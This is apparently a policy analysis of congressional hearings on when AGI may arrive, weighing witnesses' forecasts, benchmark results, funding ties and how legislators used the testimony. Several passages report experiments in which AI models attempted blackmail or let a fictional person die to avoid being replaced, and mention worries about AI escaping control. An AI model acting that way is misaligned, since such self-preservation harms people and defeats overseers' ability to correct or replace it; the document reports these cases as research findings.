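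Hammond said progress was also accelerating on work that no computer can mark, and pointed to new scientific and mathematical discoveries. When a member asked for details, he gave the example of AlphaEvolve, but it needs a program that can score its attempts, so it is better evidence about checkable work. Nobody has an automatic test for whether a foreign policy is wise or a manager has handled a dispute well. Models may carry over skills from maths to these subjects, as Schmidt hoped when he wrote of combining mathematical systems with models that are good at language. If they don't, AI could be superhuman at maths for years while remaining mediocre at much else.

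### Where the dates came from

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most exact date at the June hearing, where he testified alongside Beall and Mahnken. He was forecasting "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. His forecast became more definite during the hearing, which lasted less than two hours. In his opening statement, he said he believed powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He later answered a question by saying that Anthropic expected truly transformative technology to arrive at the end of 2026. Near the end, he summarised his own timeline for Representative Khanna, saying that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027.

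Hammond repeated Clark's date to the Oversight subcommittee in September as his main evidence of what the companies expected. He named Clark as his source and kept some of the doubt by saying "as soon as". His own date, 2029, was two or three years later. Members who heard near dates from Clark, Schmidt, Beall and Hammond within six months had not heard four independent estimates, because Clark spoke for a company, Schmidt cited "some people" and the industry, and Beall cited a consensus named after the city where many of those companies are based.

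Insiders' beliefs are still evidence, because insiders see new models before anyone else. Schmidt told the Energy and Commerce Committee that he took part in an informal weekly discussion about keeping the models safe. Clark said that for two and a half years, every leading AI company had underestimated how much computing power it would need. This record of being too cautious about demand counts in the insiders' favour, but it does not show that the companies are too cautious about AGI.

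Insiders also have reasons to want Congress to believe them. Clark asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, which is much easier to justify if transformative AI is coming by then. He also asked for stronger export controls and for government testing of models, including Anthropic's own. And he disclosed that one of Anthropic's models had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in an experiment, which a company that only wanted to sell its products would be unlikely to volunteer. So his motives were probably mixed, and they aren't evidence for or against the date.

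Of the witnesses who discussed near dates, Hammond came closest to offering evidence that did not depend on the companies' expectations. METR measures what models can do, regardless of what their makers predict, and anyone can dispute its choice of tasks or its arithmetic. Kurzweil's forecast is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, so he cannot have made it to help them raise money. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some were bound to choose a year that later looked reasonable. Hammond chose Kurzweil's forecast in 2025, when he already knew how its first 26 years had gone.

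Schmidt gave an argument about how AI might improve itself, which members could assess, but he did not connect it to the figure of "3 to 4 years". Beall gave neither a measurement nor an argument for his "several years". None of the three could show members what the companies' unreleased models could do. Hammond's proposal that the government monitor the most advanced systems in real time would have let officials find out, and compare the next executive's prediction with the systems it was based on.

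## Where the witnesses disagree and what the evidence shows

The witnesses disagreed about what would count as AGI, how far to trust company insiders, and whether Congress needed a date at all. Journalists and other critics also questioned whether some witnesses were independent of the companies they were assessing. By December 2026, new evidence had emerged on all four questions, and the first predicted dates had passed.

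### When the predictions fall due

The table counts each prediction from the day someone made it. A prediction expires only when the later date passes.

| Prediction | Earliest date | Latest date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, September 2025: superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians are plausible | None given | End of 2025 | Expired |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025 | April 2026 | Expired |
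| Clark, June 2025: powerful AI | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Some insiders, reported by Toner, September 2024: AGI in one to three years | September 2025 | September 2027 | Open |
| Musk, relayed by Khanna, July 2023: AGI in five to six years | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Not yet due |
| "Some people", reported by Schmidt, April 2025: human-level AI in three to four years | April 2028 | April 2029 | Not yet due |
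| Kurzweil, endorsed by Hammond: human-level AI | None given | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Chief executives, reported by Toner, May 2025: AGI in two to five years | May 2027 | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Many insiders, reported by Toner, September 2024: AGI in 10 or 20 years | September 2034 | September 2044 | Not yet due |

Musk's 2024 prediction was wrong on any broad reading. Until mid-2026, no AI agent had completed more than 4.17% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

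Hammond's forecast was closer. In November 2026, researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. If that counts as superhuman mathematics, his forecast was less than a year early.

The sceptics' claims can also be checked by specific dates. Kitchen will be proved wrong if AGI arrives before July 2028. Turner Lee rejected a 2026 date for the singularity, and she will be proved right on that point if AI still cannot build its own successors at the end of 2026.

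### What would count as AGI

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct evidence on paid work. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, AI agents attempt projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

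The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or about six of the 240 projects, and 16.1% by mid-2026. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

That is very fast progress, but it falls short of "most economically valuable work", the bar in the OpenAI definition that Saunders (2024) quoted to the Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. A score of 41.3% is under half, and matching a freelancer is easier than outperforming one, as the definition requires.

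A score of 60% would not settle the matter either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects on such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what a client wants and adapt when the client changes their mind.

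Other definitions are stricter. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human. A footnote in the article instead describes the test as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, requires AGI to be better, faster and cheaper than people, but only for most purely cognitive work.

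An AI that beats excellent professionals at 95% of the tasks in 99 occupations but only 80% of the tasks in the hundredth would easily pass a test based on most work and fail one based on every occupation. If it then improved only at the first 99, it would become much more useful without getting any closer to meeting the stricter definition. So a result can be strong evidence of rapid progress but little help in judging whether AGI has arrived.

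The mathematical results of 2026, which include work on the Riemann hypothesis, are a good example. Anthropic reported that its new models took 30 hours to formalise Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. The models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

These results support Hammond and Schmidt's 2025 argument that AI would advance fastest where a computer can check the answer. But they are weak evidence about work that a computer can't check, and every definition of AGI in this dispute includes a lot of such work.

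AI research is a harder test, because it mixes programming with judgement. OpenAI published figures on its own staff's use of AI agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the agents completed more of the work without human help in October than in March:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
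|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. It understates the agents' improvement if researchers started handing over harder work, and overstates it if they learned to pick tasks that suited the agents.

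OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a willingness to lose 40% of staff means that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain from a tool, but a team with access to AGI could presumably give up nearly all its staff. Judging by these figures, AI does not yet build its own successors without people, and Turner Lee will probably be right about 2026.

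Better tests alone cannot settle a dispute about the definition of AGI. People would have to agree on a definition before the results came in, and Omaar proposed an institute for that purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a rougher method, which counts AGI as existing when more than half of its panel agree that it does.

### Whether insiders' expectations are good evidence

Schmidt, Beall and Toner all told Congress what people in the industry expected. The best comparison is with forecasters who mostly work outside it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's first forecasts fell far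 short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The experts also said when they expected this if it happened at all, and their median was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These years are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' medians together gives a rough overall forecast:

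| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, nearly thirty years after Hammond's date. Some of that gap comes from the panel's demanding definition. Someone could expect human-level AI by OpenAI's definition in 2032 and still doubt that it would beat top professionals in every office job before 2045.

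The panel has also made mistakes, so far by expecting too little of AI. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. The proof came the following year, about 14 years before the deadline. Few people who gave a 60% chance can have expected it so soon, though a 60% forecast is not wrong when the event happens.

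The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success, a stricter version of the METR measure that Hammond cited. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If task length keeps doubling every four to seven months from about three hours, it will reach eight hours between late October 2026 and late February 2027. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so it may be difficult to say exactly when AI passes eight hours.

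Outsiders have therefore predicted particular skills too late, and at least one prominent insider has predicted general intelligence too early. Insiders see what the next model can do in mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest, and may assume that other abilities will follow, while outsiders remember how often AI has disappointed people.

Forecasters who follow the evidence closely have changed their minds in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The insiders' expectations that a witness passes on can shift by years within months. Surveying more experts does not remove the problem, because Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement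 among experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

One expired prediction from Musk is too small a sample for judging insiders as a group. Congress will have more evidence by October 2027, when Clark's date and the shorter of the two ranges Toner gave in 2024 will both have expired. It would learn faster by asking executives for probabilities of results that can be measured within a year, such as the next Remote Labor Index score, and recording their answers. OpenAI has renewed a proposal that labs publish indicators of whether AI is speeding up its own development, which would give Congress some of the data it needs.

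### Whether policy needs a date

Toner and Mitre said Congress could start preparing without knowing when AGI will arrive. The 2026 forecasts allow a rough check of that claim, using the invented costs from the earlier example. In that example, the cheap package was worth adopting if the chance of AGI within five years was above 4%, and the costly licensing agency was the best option above 19%.

The expert panel's answers imply a 20% chance by 2039, 13 years away. Its chance for the next five years must be lower, and 5% is a reasonable guess. Someone who shares Hammond's view would presumably say at least 50%. At those costs, a legislator who trusted the panel would fund the cheap package, though only just, and one who trusted Hammond would pay for the agency. Toner and Mitre were right about the measures they mostly proposed, but a legislator's vote on expensive or restrictive measures depends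 on when they expect AGI to arrive.

The arrival date also matters for anything slow to build. A power line that takes Schmidt's average of 18 years would be ready in 2044 if work began now, before the panel's median of 2050 but after every date the executives gave. Moving chip production, which Amodei estimated would take five to seven years, would finish between late 2031 and late 2033, after Hammond's date for AGI but before most of the panel's. These projects may be worth building anyway, but AGI justifies them only on some timelines.

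If-then rules depend on tests of what AI can do instead of a predicted date for AGI. METR has found that these abilities are getting harder to measure, which is a reason not to rely too much on such rules. It would be safer to combine tests with cruder triggers, such as Alstott's computing threshold, so that one can catch what the other misses.

Some legislators wanted to hear about specific dangers rather than a date for AGI. Representative Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the House's AI task force, told Politico in 2024 that being scared of advanced models was not enough for him to legislate. He first wanted to know exactly which danger a law would prevent, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Mitre's five problems and Alstott's account of biological attacks come closer to answering him than any forecast of AGI does.

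To find out how much a witness's advice depends on timing, members could ask what the witness would recommend if AGI were certain to arrive in 2029, and what they would recommend if it were certain not to arrive before 2060. Congress can vote on any recommendation that appears in both answers without settling the date, but for the rest it has to decide whose forecast it believes.

### Whether the witnesses are independent of the companies

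Toner had the most direct link to an AI company because she had sat on OpenAI's board. She left after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. She wrote in her 2024 statement that her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She might have judged the company too harshly after falling out with its chief executive, but she had little reason to help it raise money.

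Most of the other links run through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long treated catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a priority. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the grant that launched CSET. The grants to RAND appear in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures; in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*; and in later entries for Good Ventures' 2024 and 2025 gifts.

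| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the think tank |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Continued support |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
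| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a China centre |

CSET received $97 million and RAND $21 million. The money mattered far more to CSET, because RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year. But Matheny could spend all four grants to RAND at his discretion, so they could still greatly affect RAND's work on AI.

The best-known criticism came in October 2023, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The article also listed Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. The organization had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's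 board. Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing. One of them was Venkatasubramanian, who had testified beside Matheny that March. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the licensing system some of these analysts favoured would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

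The organisations rejected the criticism:

- RAND said that strict rules stopped any funder from influencing its conclusions, that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations, and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.
- CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms.
- Open Philanthropy said its OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the biggest companies most.
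- Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their views on long-term risk.

Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

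CSET had named Open Philanthropy as its main funder when it announced the 2021 grant, so Fortune (2023) made the arrangement sound more secret than it was by describing the influence as covert. Politico reported a better example of secrecy. In April 2023, five months before he testified, Alstott emailed people outside RAND a proposal for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the document was not yet final.

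The accounts also differ on how much money RAND received. Politico described a $10 million grant to RAND for biosecurity in May 2023, which does not match the October grant in the table. In a hostile letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), put the year's total at $16 million, which matches the table. If the grant Politico described was separate, RAND received about $31 million rather than $21 million.

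The witnesses from RAND and CSET did not give near dates for AGI, which they would have been expected to do if the funding had bought such predictions. Matheny said he did not know how close AGI was, Murdick thought there was "some time", Mitre went no further than "plausible", and Toner reported other people's estimates. Matheny gave his answer in March 2023, before RAND's first grant in the table and six months before he joined Anthropic's trust. He gave no date after the grant either. Murdick and Alstott also disagreed in front of senators about how much AI would help terrorists.

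The funding probably affected which subjects witnesses raised more than what they said about them. A grantmaker worried about catastrophe can pay people who already share that worry, and doesn't have to tell them what to say. Without that money, Congress might well have heard less about engineered viruses and computing thresholds and more about discrimination or copyright. The funding therefore influenced policy, but that does not make the warnings false.

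Money on the other side is harder to trace. Politico reported in 2024 that IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign against strict AI rules, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, but lobbying is different from paying for a think tank's research. ITIF and Brookings, where Omaar and Turner Lee worked, both name technology companies among their donors. Such gifts often support the whole institution, so they are hard to connect to one analyst's view of AGI. None of this shows that companies paid for scepticism about the executives' dates, and companies hoping to raise money for AGI would have had little reason to do so.

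Schmidt had the clearest interests of any witness who discussed near dates for AGI. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Winters (2022) said in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies while his charity indirectly paid the salaries of some White House science staff.

A fair test of independence would compare analysts with different funders who answered the same question under the same definition. The hearings came close only once, in July 2023, when Khanna asked a whole panel about Musk's predicted date, but that panel included nobody from RAND or CSET. Better disclosure would also help. House rules require outside witnesses to declare federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not gifts to their employers from American foundations or companies. If the form covered those gifts, members could see who paid for AEI's and Brookings's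 work as easily as for RAND's and CSET's.

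## How legislators used the testimony during hearings

At a hearing on 17 September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal gave a date for AGI before any witness had spoken. He used it to argue for licensing AI developers, an idea he had backed since at least July 2023. By the end of the hearing, he had decided that the date was not very important.

Most members paid little attention to when AGI might arrive. AGI came up at the 2025 hearings where Jim Mitre of RAND and Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments testified, but no member at either hearing asked about timing.

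### What Blumenthal did with Toner's estimates

According to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal said in his opening statement that the idea of AGI in 10 or 20 years was "very far from science fiction". He then said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction, in fact, before this committee". Both ranges match those in Helen Toner's written statement, which the subcommittee already had.

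| Toner's written statement | Blumenthal's opening statement |
|---|---|
| "Many" of those involved thought AGI achievable within 10 or 20 years, and "some" in as little as one to three | One to three years was the "latest" prediction |
| The estimates came from scientists and engineers at AI companies | Somebody had made the prediction "before this committee" |
| The shortest estimates might turn out to be wrong | Left out |
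| Experts disagreed wildly, and no neutral method existed for deciding between them | Left out |
| She did not know how long there was to prepare | Left out |

Blumenthal's word "latest" probably misled listeners most. It suggests that experts had shortened their AGI estimate from 10 or 20 years to one to three. Toner was describing two groups who disagreed at the same time, and her words "many" and "some" imply that the group with the longer timeline was bigger. She also said "as little as" one to three years, meaning the earliest the more bullish insiders thought possible, but Blumenthal presented it as the forecast.

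He may also have been thinking of William Saunders, who considered AGI plausible in as little as three years. However, Saunders did not predict that it would arrive that soon, and he did not mention a one-year timeline.

Blumenthal called the date a prediction and mentioned the longer range first. He was cutting his remarks short because other senators had arrived. A few minutes later Toner gave both ranges herself, qualified with "many" and "some", but the audience heard no warning about the shortest estimates until she answered a question from Senator Josh Hawley.

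Blumenthal probably wasn't saying that AGI had already arrived, though Hendrix's transcript is unclear because "It's here and now" is followed immediately by "one to three years". In July 2023 he had told the same subcommittee, about AI in general, "It's not even the future. It's here and now." He seems to use the phrase to convey urgency.

Blumenthal had also shortened a timeline at that earlier hearing. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he says "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for the worst biological dangers, and adds that it may be shorter. Dario Amodei's estimate was two to three years. Two hearings are too few to establish a pattern, but at both Blumenthal presented the low end of a range as the witnesses' view.

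During questions in September 2024, he read out Toner's sentence about how fragile OpenAI's internal guardrails were when money was at stake, and asked what she had in mind. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. This gave senators a specific event to look into. Nobody asked her for similar detail about the one-to-three-year estimate, such as who held it or how many people did.

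### Hawley on who had a financial interest

In his opening statement, Hawley, the senior Republican, contrasted the day's witnesses with the executives who had testified previously. He said the executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He thought the new witnesses had less reason to sound optimistic, and that the hearing would start to test the executives' promises.

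He was talking about promises that AI would be wonderful for the country and its workers, not about when AGI would arrive, so his contrast is less helpful on that question. Toner had no obvious stake in a near date, but the estimates she passed on came from people inside the companies, some of whom did. Even if she reported those estimates accurately, her apparent lack of a stake did not make them more reliable.

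Hawley used Toner's testimony to check OpenAI's claims about its safety work. He read her part of Sam Altman's earlier testimony, in which Altman said that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before every release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. She added that a company could truthfully claim to have done safety work whether its safety team joined a project at the start or only a couple of weeks before launch. Her answer was more useful than a yes or no because it gave senators specific questions to ask Altman next time.

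Hawley also asked her to expand on her written argument that competition with China was a poor excuse for leaving AI unregulated. He had heard many witnesses say the opposite and again wanted a second opinion. She said China regulated its own AI companies fairly heavily, was short of advanced chips and was scrambling to keep up.

This was the last of six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She argues that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and shaped how senators understood AI. She also argues that the industry's stories about the technology made some kinds of regulation look natural and others infeasible or even anti-American.

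The AGI dates fit part of that argument. An expectation common inside a few companies reached a senator through a think-tank analyst, and the senator's opening statement left out its qualifications. But Leach is a critic of the industry who considers the term "AI" misleading, and the September hearing fits her argument less well because all four witnesses wanted Congress to regulate the companies. Toner and Saunders gave the near dates as a reason to do it soon.

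### The closing question

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said he would not ask "the 64 billion question" of when AI would be as smart as people, then invited anyone who wished to answer it. He thought the date mattered because companies would put such a system on the market as soon as they had it, whether or not standards existed.

Saunders answered first. He estimated at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, but said it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. This changed the question slightly, since an AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without being as smart as a person. Even so, his figure is the best indication from that day of how likely anyone thought the short dates were. A senator who had heard that "the latest prediction" was one to three years might reasonably have thought AGI was more likely than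 not by 2027, but Saunders, who was as worried as anyone in the room, put the chance of something comparable at or slightly above 10%.

David Evan Harris argued that the date of AGI's arrival might not matter, because people with different worries about AI wanted much the same laws. Margaret Mitchell questioned the goal of AGI. She understood the idea of a system that did well on many tasks people do, but thought it was a mistake to add those tasks together and call the result human-like. She suggested building separate models for particular tasks, which developers could test more rigorously and control more easily. Toner, the only think-tank witness, did not take up the invitation.

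Blumenthal sided with Harris. He said the date was not that important because AI was already causing harm and Congress needed to act immediately. If someone told him not to worry for five or ten years, he said, "I wouldn't believe that person anyway", because the consequences of getting it wrong were so disastrous. He compared following such advice to ignoring the next pandemic because it might be a century away.

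Blumenthal's first reason is sound for laws against harms that already exist, such as the sexual images of children he had raised earlier in the hearing. His second reason confuses how bad a disaster would be, which is a reason to prepare, with evidence about when it will happen. Someone who accepts short estimates but refuses to believe long ones will conclude that AGI is near regardless of the evidence. Blumenthal could have argued instead that he would prepare even if he believed a long estimate.

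Blumenthal's proposals did not depend on when AGI would arrive. He had listed a licensing regime, outside audits and a new regulatory body in July 2023, more than a year before he quoted Toner's range for AGI's arrival. Saunders praised the framework Blumenthal had drafted with Hawley, as did Toner in her written statement. When Senator Dick Durbin asked whether government could regulate AI at all, Harris referred him to the framework, and Durbin replied that he had been hoping for that answer.

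Senator Marsha Blackburn was the only other senator to mention AGI. She asked Toner whether AI that could act on its own was part of AGI, and Toner said the two were closely related. Blackburn then talked about Tennessee's musicians and her bill to stop AI companies from copying their voices.

### Senators' questions to Mitre

Far fewer legislators attended the hearing on 25 March 2025 at which Mitre testified. Only two of the nine members of the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity were there: its chairman, Mike Rounds, and its senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen. Gary Peters, who had asked Jason Matheny about AGI two years earlier, belonged to the subcommittee but is not listed as present.

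Mitre devoted his opening statement to AGI. After that, nobody used the term again in the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, including Mitre. The senators asked instead about:

- adoption: how the armed forces could buy AI faster, what "agentic warfare" meant, and what to do with military data that nobody was using
- control: when a person should make a decision, when a person should only supervise, and when a machine should act alone, as it might against an incoming missile
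- benchmarks: how to test AI and limit its risks without stifling innovation
- energy: how to power the data centres, many of them in Rosen's state of Nevada
- workforce: how to train more people to work on AI

These questions were reasonable for a hearing called "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities", and the other two witnesses, from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere, were there to discuss military uses. Mitre had given no date for AGI's arrival that the senators could question. The senators had also just come from a closed session with military AI experts, and may have discussed AGI there.

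Some of the legislators' questions had different answers depending on when AGI might arrive. Rosen, a former computer programmer, said in her opening statement that AI could supplement programmers' skills, adding, "I know it doesn't replace us, that's for sure." A few minutes later Mitre described a hypothetical model that could match a million top programmers, but Rosen did not come back to it. At the end of the hearing she asked how Congress could help train more coders and engineers. Money spent training coders might be worthwhile if Mitre's hypothetical model is twenty years away but largely wasted if it is three years away.

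Rounds came closer to Mitre's subject when he asked about weapons that act without a person deciding. Mitre said the Defense Department should consider whether it needed kill switches and what it would do if a model broke out of its intended limits and began acting elsewhere in cyberspace. When Mitre said the department was not doing enough to anticipate the AI of the next few years, Rounds asked whether industry and the department had a regular forum for questioning each other, rather than what Mitre expected that AI to be able to do. Mitre said there was no such forum, only occasional contact, and that the government needed a secure setting for these talks. This was useful for senators to learn, because officials in such a forum could ask companies how soon they expected AGI and see some of the evidence.

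### AGI at the June 2025 hearing

On 25 June 2025, members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party talked about AGI more freely and drew on a wider range of sources. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, began by playing a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention.

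He then displayed a quotation from a press report in which OpenAI's chief scientist talked of wanting to "build a bunker before we release AGI". He used the film and the quotation to introduce a bill on AGI safety that he was working on. Neither is evidence about when AGI will arrive, and he gave no date.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, crediting Krishnamoorthi, soon testified that the architects of AI systems "are purchasing remote bunkers". According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Krishnamoorthi had said only that one scientist wanted to build a bunker. Beall may have known of other cases, but his claim drew partly on Krishnamoorthi's poster, so it is not fully independent expert evidence.

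Krishnamoorthi turned to company research when he questioned Jack Clark of Anthropic. He described an experiment in which a man called Kyle planned to replace an AI called Alex, and Alex had the chance to let him die. He said that Alex chose to save itself, and he asked Clark to confirm this. Clark answered that Anthropic put its models in extreme situations and that they "sometimes" did such things, which Krishnamoorthi took as a yes.

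Neal Dunn, a Republican, used the same kind of research more carefully. He had read in Clark's newsletter about the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and he stressed that it was an experiment. He asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies looked for such behaviour and published what they found. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Dunn also asked Mahnken about mistakes "in the AGI world", as if AGI were already on its way, but did not ask when it would arrive.

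Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now", and that many experts saw AGI as a step towards it. Beall had sounded less certain when he spoke, calling the technology theoretical. Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether an AI that escaped from any country could become an independent force that everyone else had to deal with. Mitre had warned the Senate of the same thing three months earlier. Tokuda's time had run out, so she asked for the answers in writing.

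Ritchie Torres, also a Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He used this to defend clean-energy tax credits that a bill then before Congress would have largely repealed. He argued that AI needs electricity and that most new American generating capacity was clean. He might well have defended the credits even without the AI argument.

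In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi complained that most of the hearing was rhetoric about democracies having to "win", with little thought about what winning meant, but also saw signs that members were becoming more aware of AGI. Both points seem fair. Nathaniel Moran asked what red line China must not cross. Beall's answer was AI that builds its own successors, a red line that applied to every country. Moran agreed that this was critical, then said that America had to win the race.

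Two members used a near arrival date in discussing policy. Congress was about to vote on restricting states' power to regulate AI, and Seth Moulton wanted states to keep it. Clark told him that very powerful systems would arrive in "single-digit years" and that Congress should keep the option of state rules if it did not pass federal ones. Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes that week. When Ro Khanna asked how soon the government needed standard tests for dangerous AI, Clark said ideally within a year, before he expected powerful AI to arrive.

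### Five uses of the testimony

The table groups the ways members used the testimony by how each affected what Congress learned about when AGI might arrive. Some remarks belong in more than one row, including Blumenthal's opening statement, which belongs in three.

| Use | Example | What Congress learned about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting a date | Blumenthal, September 2024 | That some people expected AGI within three years, but not who or how many |
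| Dropping a qualification | Blumenthal's "latest prediction"; Tokuda's "right now" | Less than the witness had told them |
| Asking for a second opinion | Khanna on Elon Musk's date, July 2023 | That the witnesses who gave an estimate thought Musk's date too early |
| Ignoring the forecast | Rounds and Rosen, March 2025 | Nothing |
| Supporting an existing proposal | Torres on energy; Blumenthal on licensing | Nothing new, since the proposal came first |

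Asking for a second opinion was the most informative of the five uses, but members rarely did it for dates. Twenty-three members spoke at the September 2024, March 2025 and June 2025 hearings. Six of them mentioned AGI or superintelligence, and only Blumenthal quoted a date for either or asked the witnesses for one. A smaller share of members probably raised the subject at most other AI hearings, because the witnesses at these three came prepared to discuss AGI or something close to it.

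Members also relied on a company witness for the dates they put to the most practical use. Khanna and Moulton both got theirs from Clark, who said when he expected powerful AI and what the government should do before then. Toner and Mitre had better reasons to be cautious, but neither gave a year, which a member would need to set a deadline.

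## Bills and other measures that followed

Members of Congress who heard these witnesses later wrote several frameworks and bills on advanced AI. In December 2025, Congress enacted a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, with a section ordering the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI. No known document credits any of these measures to a think-tank analyst's testimony, but the testimony may have contributed to two of them, Senator Mitt Romney's proposals and the Pentagon committee.

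### How to tell whether testimony had an effect

The best evidence that testimony influenced a measure would be explicit credit to a witness from a sponsor, in a committee report or in the measure's text. Even that would not be conclusive, because members also quote witnesses to support plans they already had.

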